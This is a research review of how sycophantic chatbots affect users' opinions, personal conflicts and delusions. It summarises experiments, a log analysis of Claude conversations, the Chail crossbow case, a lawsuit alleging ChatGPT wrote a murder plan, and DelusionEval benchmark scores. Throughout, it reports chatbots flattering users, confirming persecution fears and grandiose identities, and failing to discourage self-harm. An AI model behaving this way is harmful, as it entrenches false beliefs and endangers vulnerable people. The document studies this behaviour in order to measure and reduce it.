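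The ordinary chatbot behaved much like the one instructed to confirm people's guesses, but confidence rose only slightly with either. Confidence fell much more among people who saw random numbers, most of whom learned that their guess was wrong without finding the right one. An agreeable chatbot may therefore do harm mainly by sparing people doubts they ought to have. The experiment had no group without a chatbot, so it does not show whether people would have become just as confident working alone. Wason's original participants, who had no chatbot, also tended to test only numbers that fitted their guess. The experiment also doesn't show how people respond when an opinion is tied to their identity, because guesses about a number sequence don't matter to their friends.

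### Agreement in spoken conversations

A chatbot can also be sycophantic in manner, for example by praising someone's insight while arguing against their view. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate manner from argument. Its 616 British participants rated feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Most then spoke aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to maintain that feminism has not gone far enough and another to maintain that it has gone too far. A third had no assigned position, and none of the three was instructed to persuade.

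Compared with the control group, the chatbot that said "not far enough" moved people 0.96 points towards its position, and the one that said "too far" moved them 0.38 points towards its own. The chatbot with no assigned position also moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough", so it did not simply reinforce what each person already believed.

A language model classified 87% to 98% of conversations as sycophantic, depending on the chatbot version. A conversation counted as sycophantic if the chatbot reinforced the person's opinion and avoided really challenging it. Disagreeing too gently to register as a challenge could count as avoidance. Sycophancy was not associated with opinion change, but in sycophantic conversations people enjoyed the conversation more, found the chatbot more persuasive and felt that it agreed with them more.

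Frantzi and colleagues did not assign sycophancy at random, and only about 40 of the 452 conversations lacked it. Its estimated association with opinion change was −0.05 points, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.54 to 0.44, so they could have missed an effect as large as that of the "too far" chatbot. An average association could also hide people on each side becoming more extreme, but the researchers found no significant evidence that the association depended on people's starting opinions.

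Their results also provide a rough version of Conlon and Schwardmann's measure for a contested political topic. In the control group, each point of difference between two people's first ratings predicted a difference of 1.02 points between their final ratings. After a conversation with the chatbot with no assigned position, the figure was 0.90. Two people who began 5 points apart would therefore finish about 4.5 points apart, compared with 5.1 in the control group. The gap narrowed a little despite near-universal sycophancy, mainly because people who disagreed with the chatbot's own leaning moved further than others.

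### Reconciling the results

Ordinary chatbots produce less disagreement than the headlines suggest. Rathje and colleagues did not find that an ordinary chatbot made political attitudes more extreme, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that one made decisions less polarised. In the voice study, opinions on feminism moved slightly closer together. Only the number puzzle suggests that an unmodified chatbot entrenches people's mistakes. That task involved asking for examples, whereas people usually ask chatbots for information or advice. GPT-5.1 may have treated a request for another sequence as a request to illustrate the person's guess.

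Across the studies, selective information also generally matters more than warmth. In the thirty decisions, the share of supporting arguments was the best predictor of how far a conversation polarised choices, and flattery was the worst. This fits the results on political chatbots with and without facts, and the earlier finding that facts account for most of the effect when a chatbot argues against someone.

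Differences in the strength of the instructions may explain why explicit sycophancy polarised political attitudes but not decisions. Nearly a quarter of the arguments from even Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot supported the other side. Across their tasks, each extra percentage point of supporting arguments was associated with a shift of about 0.011 standard deviations towards polarisation. If this trend continued, a chatbot that gave only supporting arguments would widen the gap by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with no conversation. This extrapolation is a guess, but it shows that the two results could be compatible.

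People also had different reasons to listen. Someone who can lose money on a bad investment benefits from hearing about its risks, but people don't earn money for having a sound view on abortion. Most people had probably never thought about the decision problems before, while many had held their political views for years and shared them with friends. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm where identity or self-image is at stake, citing research on politics and on chatbots that take a user's side in personal disputes. However, they found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with a correct answer and those without. The type of task therefore explains less than one might expect, unless identity has an effect that tasks such as sharing $3 with a stranger do not capture.

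People might also respond differently to agreement from a member of their own group than to agreement from a neutral assistant. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) varied agreement and group identity separately, giving chatbots that agreed or disagreed with people either an in-group or an out-group identity. Most agreeable chatbots show no sign of shared identity other than their agreement.

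Neither incentives nor identity explains why GPT-4 did not strengthen people's attitudes in the earlier experiment on political issues, while Rathje and colleagues' chatbots did. The earlier experiment may have missed an effect of 2 or 3 points, or later models may supply better facts, but nobody has tested either explanation by running the two designs side by side.

The studies also differ on whether people want more agreement. Rathje and colleagues' participants preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may like a chatbot that is mostly on their side but dislike one that never objects. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies have already found roughly the level people like. They sent their opening messages to 54 other models,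 all of which favoured the user's leaning, and found no significant increase in sycophancy since 2024. But their participants judged advice on tasks such as tax estimates and coffee prices, and the steelworker may want something different when he talks to a chatbot about the mill.

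## Chatbots that take the user's side in personal conflicts

People also tell chatbots about their quarrels with partners, friends and relatives, and two overlapping teams of researchers have tested what happens when the chatbot takes the user's side. Their experiments are the closest so far to a test of confirming a grievance. But most of the participants had upset somebody else and were told they had done nothing wrong, whereas the steelworker is told that others have wronged him.

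### How often models affirm people's actions

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how 11 language models respond when people describe their own behaviour. They used three collections of text:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, with human replies from advice columnists or the discussion website Reddit
- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all from cases in which readers had decided that they were
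- 6,560 statements that mention a potentially harmful action, such as forging a former supervisor's signature

GPT-4o sorted the replies to the first and third collections by whether they explicitly affirmed what the person had done or planned to do, explicitly declined to affirm it, affirmed it only by implication, or were neutral. Human raters could not reliably tell the last two categories apart, so the researchers left both out of their main measure:

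$$\text{endorsement rate} = \frac{\text{affirming replies}}{\text{affirming replies} + \text{non-affirming replies}}$$

Models reportedly affirmed people's actions 49% more often than humans did, which seems to be a difference in percentage points. On the requests for advice, models affirmed people about 87% of the time on average and humans 39%, so the models did so more than twice as often. On the Reddit forum, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of the cases in which readers had blamed the writer. For example, one group had hung their rubbish from a tree because the park had no bins, and GPT-4o called their intention to clean up commendable. The models affirmed harmful actions 47% of the time, with no human replies for comparison.

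Most replies to the requests for advice did not count towards the rate, because they took no explicit position. An earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), contains the full counts, which give these shares:

| Replies to requests for advice | Humans | Average of the 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly affirmed the action | 12% | 25% |
| Explicitly declined to affirm it | 19% | 3% |
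| Neither | 68% | 72% |

The models affirmed people about twice as often as humans did, but the bigger difference was that they hardly ever criticised anyone. Cheng told Stanford University (2026), "By default, AI advice does not tell people that they're wrong".

The 39% human standard is open to dispute. In a letter to *Science*, quoted on the blog Simanaitis Says (2026), the biologist Shaoshuai Meng questioned using highly rated online comments as a baseline. The researchers replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that any single baseline is imperfect, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. A friend would probably be kinder than a stranger on Reddit. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

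### Imagined and remembered conflicts

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the Reddit forum. In one dispute, the writer tells relatives at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. Half the participants read GPT-4o's original reply, which said that the writer was not in the wrong. The others read a version that GPT-4o had rewritten in the same style to agree with the top Reddit comment that the writer was in the wrong.

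In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict, such as one over leaving a sibling out of a party, and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and another to treat them as the opposite. Both versions had to be polite and empathic, and neither could suggest an action such as apologising unless the person asked about it.

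Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 whether their behaviour had been right or wrong. To measure willingness to repair the conflict, the researchers averaged their agreement with three statements: that they should apologise, that they should do something to make things better, and that they should change something about themselves. The differences between the affirming and critical conditions, in points, were:

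| Outcome | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Wish to return for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

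All these differences were statistically significant, but they were smaller when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because those people already had a view of what had happened. Even so, 1.03 points is about a sixth of the scale's range. In the study of sycophantic chatbots and gun control, people's views after agreement and after disagreement differed in extremity by about a twentieth of the range. People may be easier to sway about a quarrel than about politics, and Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose conflicts in which either side could have a case.

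The first experiment also compared a warm, chatty style with a plain one, and in the second, participants were told that either a human or an AI had written the reply. Participants trusted the writer more when told it was a human, but neither the style nor the stated author significantly affected their sense of being right or their willingness to repair the conflict.

The outcomes were mostly ratings and intentions, and nobody checked whether participants in the third experiment later apologised to anyone. The closest measure of behaviour was a message that participants wrote to the other person in the imagined dispute. About 75% apologised or admitted fault after the critical reply, compared with 50% after the affirming one. But participants in the first experiment were instructed to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, so some may have just repeated the verdict they had read.

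Cheng and colleagues also looked for a mechanism in the real conversations. The affirming chatbot mentioned the other person less often than the critical one did, and fewer than 10% of its messages considered that person's point of view. Affirmation may therefore make people less willing to apologise by keeping their attention on themselves. This would resemble the effect of one-sided facts in political conversations, where people also hear too little about the other side. However, the analysis was exploratory, and a chatbot can hardly explain why someone was wrong without mentioning the person they hurt.

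### Affirmation without a critic

The larger problem is that these experiments compare affirmation with criticism. Participants rated themselves only after the conversation, so the one-point difference could mean that the affirming chatbot made people surer of themselves, that the critical one gave them doubts, or both. The affirming chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as GPT-4o and GPT-5 did without special instructions, but the critical chatbot was unusual, because ordinary chatbots rarely tell people that their behaviour was morally unacceptable.

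An older experiment without AI suggests that criticism alone can account for such a difference. In *The Power of Invalidating Communication*, Greville-Harris, Hempel and colleagues gave 90 volunteers mental arithmetic that nobody could finish in time. An experimenter then told some that their frustration was normal, told others that they shouldn't feel that way, and gave the rest no feedback. Those told their feelings were normal did not differ significantly from those who received no feedback, while those told their feelings were wrong showed more stress on several measures. Without the no-feedback group, validation would have looked helpful even though it had no detectable effect.

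Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition. They had found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) varies the degree of affirmation in replies to conflicts, from neutral to glorifying the user, but it measures people's opinions of the chatbot, not of the conflict.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, did build a neutral chatbot. They argue that affirmation and challenge may each have effects of their own, so that only a comparison with neutral replies can isolate affirmation. Their five studies, with 3,075 people and 12,766 conversations, used up to three versions of GPT-4o:

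| Chatbot | How it responded |
|---|---|
| Affirming | Agreed with the person's views and supported them |
| Neutral | Presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing |
| Challenging | Questioned the person's views and offered counter-arguments |

GPT-4o tends to express approval even when it isn't told to, so the researchers passed each neutral reply through the model a second time to remove validating language.

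This comparison did not produce an effect close to the one Cheng and colleagues found. In an additional study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the affirming chatbot did not lead people to blame the other person in a conflict more, or to consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. This weakens the idea that affirmation works by narrowing people's attention. It does not directly contradict the earlier results, because blaming someone else is different from feeling in the right. But it suggests much of the earlier effect may have come from the critical chatbot, which prompted people to see their own part in the quarrel.

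### Three weeks of conversations

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues were mainly interested in how affirmation affects people's other relationships. They first surveyed 228 people about what they wanted when talking over a personal problem, and found that people cared more about getting emotional support (understanding and care) and esteem support (recognition of their strengths) from someone close to them than from an AI. But among 391 people who discussed a real problem, those who talked with the affirming chatbot rated its emotional support 0.54 standard deviations higher, and its esteem support 0.73 higher, than those who talked with the neutral chatbot rated theirs. They did not find its practical advice significantly more informative.

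In a third study, 592 people discussed a problem with one of these two chatbots and then thought about raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the affirming chatbot expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (0.18 standard deviations) and were more inclined to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 standard deviations).

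The main trial lasted three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to one of the three chatbots or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations on topics such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which people might be acting unwisely, so that uncritical approval could do harm. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the affirming one had these effects:

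| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the chatbot as a source of advice | 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale |
| How much more people felt understood by other people than by the chatbot | 0.13 points, against 0.56 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference |
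| Certainty about their own perspective | No significant difference |
| Rating themselves above the average person | No significant difference |

The affirming chatbot therefore came closer to rivaling friends and family, although people did not see them any less. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues suggest that satisfaction fell because human company seemed less special once a chatbot offered nearly as much understanding. Their statistical analysis is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it, because they did not randomly assign how well people felt understood.

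Satisfaction fell by only 0.19 points, and the researchers had planned the measure as exploratory. The group without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys, so the weekly ratings could not show whether satisfaction would have been higher with no chatbot. Emotional well-being was similar whichever chatbot people used. The three-week trial was too short to show whether these small differences would grow over months or disappear as the novelty wore off.

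The results on certainty and self-image are evidence against the concern that steady approval makes people increasingly sure of themselves. Even after 12 conversations, participants did not show the inflated self-ratings found in the experiments on political opinions.

Many people still preferred the affirming chatbot. In the fifth study, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one. Those who did were more likely than the others to say their choice had understood them best, but not more likely to say it had given the most useful advice.

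### Outcomes missing from an opinion-shift test

Suppose the steelworker's brother is one of the people who call him backward, and the two have stopped speaking. An evening with his chatbot might leave the steelworker more certain that the quarrel was his brother's fault, less willing to ring him and apologise, and more inclined to take his next problem to the chatbot instead of his family. A test that measured only his views on tariffs would not detect these changes.

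Cheng and colleagues tested people's belief that they were in the right much as others test opinions on policy. Readiness to apologise is an intention to act, so it can be grouped with signing petitions and donating. Where people turn for support is harder to study in a single experiment because the relationship develops over many conversations. It is also the outcome where comparison with a neutral chatbot gives the best evidence that affirmation has an effect. Neither team asked about belonging to a group, such as steelworkers, which is different from feeling understood by a chatbot.

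Knowing that a chatbot flatters people may not protect them from its influence. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with the affirming chatbot from the earlier live experiment. Some saw a banner warning that it might validate them even when they were wrong. The warning made people trust the chatbot less and want to use it again less, but it did not significantly change how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict. Given the margin of error, the warning could still have had a small benefit, lowering people's sense of being right by up to about 0.2 standard deviations. Even so, the steelworker might distrust his chatbot's approval but give it more weight than his distrust would suggest.

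### Support from other people

Human confidants also take sides. *Validation of Negativity* (Lemay, Ryan and colleagues, 2020) reports seven studies of people who told someone close to them about a conflict with an outsider. *The dark side of supportive relationships*, the researchers' article in The Conversation, reports that 56% of people whose partners took their side avoided the other person afterwards, compared with 19% of those whose partners did not. The shares who wanted to see the other person "hurt and miserable" were 20% and 6%. Partners may take sides more readily in the worst quarrels, which would explain part of these gaps. But the pattern suggests that a chatbot's approval may sometimes be replacing similar approval from a husband or wife rather than a frank second opinion.

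Such support also does people good. *Spillover Effects When Taking Turns in Dyadic Coping* summarises a large body of research in which people who found their partners understanding and caring felt better, more secure and closer to them. Some people who ask whether they were in the wrong were not, and a chatbot's insistence on balance does not help them if it leads them to apologise to a bullying relative.

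The researchers who studied human confidants recommend offering sympathy first, then helping the person see the other side of the conflict. None of the chatbots in these experiments was designed to do both. The affirming ones never went on to discuss the other side, the critical one condemned people's actions from the start, and the neutral one had its sympathy edited out.

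## Confirmed grievances and delusions in real conversations

In the experiments on personal conflicts, researchers decided how far the chatbot would agree with people. Records of ordinary use show how often chatbots confirm grievances and false beliefs outside experiments. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.

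The researchers looked for what they call disempowerment, in which people come to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Someone's values are seldom clear from a conversation, so the researchers mostly rated the potential for each kind of harm as none, mild, moderate or severe.

| Potential harm | What a severe case looks like |
|---|---|
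| Reality distortion | The chatbot confirms a delusion, such as a government plot, or makes up information |
| Value judgement distortion | The user relies on the chatbot to decide what is right and wrong |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life |

Reality distortion is the category closest to confirming a grievance. The steelworker's conversation would probably not count as severe, because thinking that politicians let steel towns down is hardly a delusion. But under the rating guidelines, confident claims about other people's motives can count as distortions, so "they sold you out" might be rated as a milder one.

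### Classification without human readers

The researchers used Clio, an Anthropic tool in which language models read the conversations and people see only statistics and summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed conversations with little relevance, such as requests for technical help, and those in which users had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total. Claude Opus 4.5 rated each one and described what happened in it. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group, using illustrative phrases instead of users' exact words.

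To check Opus's ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is good enough for comparing broad topics, but less so for counting rare events. Opus rated about 1,140 conversations, or 0.076% of the total, as having severe potential for reality distortion. If it had wrongly given that rating to one in 200 of the conversations it read, about 550 of the 1,140 would be mistakes, and a check of 50 conversations could not rule this out. The first step also missed some cases. In a separate check, it removed about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

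### Rates and topics

Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because of a mental health crisis. At this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

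The risk varied widely by topic. The rate of moderate or severe cases of any kind was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% each for health and for society and culture. It was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide for someone who mainly uses a chatbot to talk about personal troubles.

### Persecution stories and grandiose identities

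In one group of severe conversations, users suspected that relatives, colleagues, criminals or intelligence agencies were following them. Claude treated ordinary events, such as technical glitches, as proof of a conspiracy, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Users asked whether they were crazy, took each reply as further evidence and described larger and larger plots. These conversations typically lasted 30 to 50 exchanges or more, and Claude rarely questioned the story or suggested professional help.

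In another group, users said they were prophets, divine beings or chosen ones, and Claude agreed. This is an extreme form of identity affirmation, because Claude confirmed who users said they were without evidence. It also shows that affirmation and belief change can overlap, since confirming an identity that is itself a false belief strengthens that belief.

In moderate and severe cases of reality distortion, Claude most often contributed by agreeing with what the user already thought, and rarely by making things up. The most common subject was what other people were thinking or feeling, and most of the conversations escalated.

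The researchers also looked for signs that users had adopted a false belief because of the conversation, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. Some users thanked Claude for opening their eyes. Others ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements, and most showed no regret. The true rate may be higher, since people who act on a false belief may never tell the chatbot. But some of the users counted may already have held the belief, or been about to end the relationship anyway.

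Opus also had to judge from the conversation alone whether a belief was false. In one of the guidelines' examples of a severe case, a user thinks their husband is poisoning them, and the chatbot urges them to leave at once without checking the claim. Many such fears are mistaken, but some are not, and a chatbot would also do harm if it taught people in real danger to doubt themselves.

### Rising rates and user approval

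Sharma and colleagues sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal conversations cannot fully explain the increase. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the rise was gradual, and users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have begun to leave ratings.

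Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, much as participants in several experiments preferred sycophantic chatbots. Approval was also above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted on Claude's advice against their own values. The low approval is partly true by definition, because the researchers used regret as one sign of such cases. People can often tell when a message to a former partner has gone badly, but someone who has adopted a false belief thinks they have learned something. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a chatbot that challenged them.

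### Messages from people who reported harm

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied a much smaller group in more depth. They collected 391,562 messages from the chatbot histories of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that they had suffered psychological harm. Many of these people came from a support group, and most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic in some way, and 37.5% gave grand significance to users or their ideas.

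The researchers excluded histories without signs of delusion and had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm, so they could not determine whether constant praise was more common among harmed users. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. Romance might have prolonged them, or it might have been more common among people who were already absorbed in their conversations.

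Transcripts can show how often a chatbot validated someone and what that person wrote next, but not what the person would have believed or done with a different chatbot, or with none. This is a particular problem with delusions, which also develop in people who have never used a chatbot. Someone becoming ill may spend hours with a chatbot because it agrees with them. To separate cause from effect, researchers need evidence from before the person's first message, and one criminal case provides some.

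### The plan to kill the Queen

On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer stopped 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. Chail was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. He pleaded guilty to three offences, one under the Treason Act 1842, and in October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years in custody, starting in a secure hospital. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) records Chail's conversations with his chatbot.

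Chail had joined Replika, an app for creating AI companions, on 2 December and named his companion Sarai. He soon told it he was an assassin. On 13 December he asked whether he was mad, delusional or insecure, and the chatbot said it did not think so. On 17 December he told it he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right. On Christmas Eve he said he would die the next day. The chatbot said it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

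Chail's grievance and his plan both predated his use of the chatbot, though these messages alone might suggest that it had talked him into the plan. He wanted revenge for the 1919 Amritsar massacre, which took place under British rule, and Hilliard found that the idea of killing the Queen had come to him early in 2021, before he became psychotic. Chail applied for military and police jobs partly to get closer to the royal family. He searched online for "Sandringham Christmas" in September and bought the crossbow on 9 November, more than three weeks before he joined Replika.

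Two of the three psychiatrists who gave evidence thought the chatbot, Sarai, might have strengthened Chail's resolve. One said his loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts would have made him particularly vulnerable to the encouragement it appeared to give. Another, instructed by the prosecution, did not think Chail was psychotic but agreed that a supportive chatbot may have reinforced his intentions. The relationship may have mattered more than any single reply. Chail said the prospect of joining Sarai after death was quite a big motive, and the judge found that he had a delusional belief that he was talking to an angel through the app.

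The same chatbot may have helped to stop Chail. On 11 December, when he said he would probably die, it told him that his purpose was to live. He told the police that he remembered this in the castle grounds and gave himself up, and the judge accepted his account.

Chail would presumably have given the same answer at the beginning and end of December if asked whether the Queen should die. His case therefore fits the idea that affirmation can strengthen an intention without changing an opinion. It does not prove that idea, because the judge did not decide whether Chail would have gone to Windsor without the chatbot.

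### An alleged case of confirmed paranoia

Later cases have led to lawsuits against chatbot companies. In November 2025, two legal organisations filed seven suits against OpenAI, with allegations that included delusions and suicide. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT fed the delusions of a North Carolina woman who believed that her husband abused her and would make sure she got no money in a divorce. The suit also alleges that ChatGPT then wrote a "personalized plan" to help her murder him and get away with it, and that OpenAI put engagement ahead of safety.

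These are one side's allegations, not a court's findings. The word "delusions" is itself part of the claim, since it implies the woman was wrong about her husband. To show that ChatGPT caused the plot, a plaintiff would need evidence of what the woman believed and intended beforehand. In Chail's case, the chatbot's effect remained uncertain even after the judge heard six days of psychiatric evidence.

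### A spiral without faulty reasoning

Batista and Griffiths showed how selected examples can make even an unbiased person too certain. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, modelled how such certainty could grow into a delusion over a long conversation. Suppose the steelworker wonders whether his old foreman has blacklisted him with other employers, and the foreman has not. In the model, each round of the conversation has four steps.

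1. The steelworker says what he thinks. If he is 60% sure of the blacklist, there is a 60% chance that he says it exists.
2. The chatbot looks at two relevant facts, such as whether an employer returned his call.
3. It reports one of them. An impartial chatbot chooses at random, while a sycophantic one chooses whatever best supports what he has just said and, in one version, can lie.
4. He updates his belief by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

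The simulations used arbitrary numbers. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing to a blacklist if there is one, and a 2/5 chance if there is not. A fact that points to a blacklist therefore multiplies the steelworker's odds by 1.5, and any other fact divides them by 1.5. He starts out 50% sure that there is a blacklist. The researchers call it a catastrophic spiral if he becomes at least 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. To reach 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, he must hear 12 more facts for the blacklist than against it, since $1.5^{12}$ is about 130.

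Researchers simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. Catastrophic spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, but occurred in half of the conversations with one that was always sycophantic and free to lie. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in one reply out of ten caused significantly more spirals than an impartial one.

A chatbot that never lies can still cause a spiral. If the steelworker says that he has been blacklisted, an always sycophantic but truthful chatbot can support him unless both facts point the other way, which gives it a chance of $1 - (3/5)^2 = 0.64$. If he says that he has not been blacklisted, it reports a fact in favour of the blacklist only when both facts point to one, which has a chance of $(2/5)^2 = 0.16$. When his confidence in the blacklist is $p$, the chance that the next fact supports it is

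$$0.64\,p + 0.16\,(1-p) = 0.16 + 0.48\,p .$$

This is more than one half once $p$ exceeds about 0.71. The conversation then tends to make him surer of the blacklist, whereas at lower values of $p$ it tends to bring him back to the truth. Starting from 50%, he reaches 77% after hearing just three more facts for the blacklist than against it.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how often. These users spiralled less than unsuspecting users, but they still spiralled more with a chatbot that was sycophantic in 10% to 50% of its replies than with an impartial one. Above 50%, they noticed the sycophancy and discounted what the chatbot told them. A truthful sycophant misled them more often than a lying one, probably because selective facts are harder to detect than lies. These results fit the experiment in which a warning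 about sycophancy lowered people's trust in a chatbot but hardly changed its influence.

The model makes strong assumptions. The user who does not know about sycophancy reasons perfectly, but from a false belief about the source. There are only two possible answers, and users never stop talking to the chatbot or hear anything from anyone else. Hearing from other people can change the result. If the steelworker is almost certain of the blacklist but hears two impartial facts from other people for every one from the truthful sycophant, on average 48% of what he hears will support the blacklist, so he will tend to drift back towards the truth. If he hears only one outside fact for each of the chatbot's, the figure is 52%, and he will not tend to drift back.

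The simulated user also differs from a person with a clinical delusion, which psychiatrists define as a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence. A Bayesian who is 99% sure of the blacklist would return to about 50% after roughly a dozen facts against it. The model better explains how a suspicion could grow than why someone would keep it when relatives and doctors all disagree.

### Scoring models on real conversations

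Developers can test whether their models confirm delusions without waiting for anyone to be harmed. An early test, *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), used 16 invented cases of 12 turns each. The best current test, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), uses 589 excerpts of up to about 20 messages from the real chatbot histories of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm.

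The model being tested receives a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. GPT-5.1 then scores the reply from 0 to 10 for a particular behaviour, and the researchers count the behaviour as present if the score reaches a set threshold. They do not add the new reply to the conversation. For the next item, the model receives a longer part of the original transcript. The table gives the percentage of replies that showed four of the 16 behaviours:

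| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Gave grand significance to the user or their ideas | Dismissed contrary evidence | Affirmed or encouraged the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 0.2 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3 | 22.3 | 1.0 | 73.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1 | 33.3 | 4.4 | 82.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3 | 49.1 | 6.9 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o | 36.7 | 45.1 | 5.7 | 88.6 |
| Original replies | 85.4 | 81.8 | 22.4 | 97.9 |

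The original replies score so badly partly because the researchers chose excerpts in which the behaviour had occurred. GPT-4o wrote most of those replies, but it endorsed delusions far less often when the researchers ran it again. The rerun is therefore a fairer baseline for judging newer models. GPT-5.4 did much better than that baseline, and Grok 4.20 did worse.

GPT-5.4 affirmed users in most of its replies but almost never endorsed a delusion, so a chatbot can be warm to someone without confirming what they believe. However, the test has no category for ordinary grievances. If a chatbot told the steelworker that his anger was justified, the reply would probably count as affirmation, which isn't necessarily harmful, rather than as endorsement of a delusion.

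Short tests may make models look safer than they are. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of its replies, and in 41.1% when the researchers added 350 earlier messages from the same conversation. They estimated that each extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional content by about 4 percentage points but had no clear effect on sycophancy.

The scoring is also imperfect. In earlier checks, a language model using the same scoring method agreed with the majority of human raters about 78% of the time. Some replies are hard for people to classify too. A rater in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, noticed that GPT-5 could steer a user away from a delusion and reinforce it in the same sentence.

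*DelusionEval* measures what a model writes, not how it affects the reader. In the transcripts, each user's next message responds to the original chatbot. A user who had instead seen GPT-5.4 decline to endorse the delusion might have reconsidered, argued back or switched to a chatbot that agreed.

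## What a test of identity affirmation would have to record

To find out how a chatbot's replies affect people like the steelworker, researchers have to ask them about more than the tariff. They would also need to record how sure people are of their views, whether they treat the issue as a moral one, how attached they are to their group, how hostile they feel towards the other side, what they are willing to do, how much they change their views when they later see fair evidence against them, and how much of any effect remains after some weeks.

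Psychologists already have scales for most of these. They usually report a scale's reliability as Cronbach's alpha, which normally lies between 0 and 1 and shows how closely people's answers to its questions agree with one another. For $k$ questions whose answers have an average correlation of $\bar{r}$, it is roughly

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar{r}}{1+(k-1)\,\bar{r}} .$$

Seven questions with an average correlation of 0.43 give an alpha of 0.84. Adding questions raises alpha, so long scales tend to look more reliable. Researchers may also report a test-retest correlation, which measures whether people who scored higher than others still do months later.

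### Certainty and moral conviction

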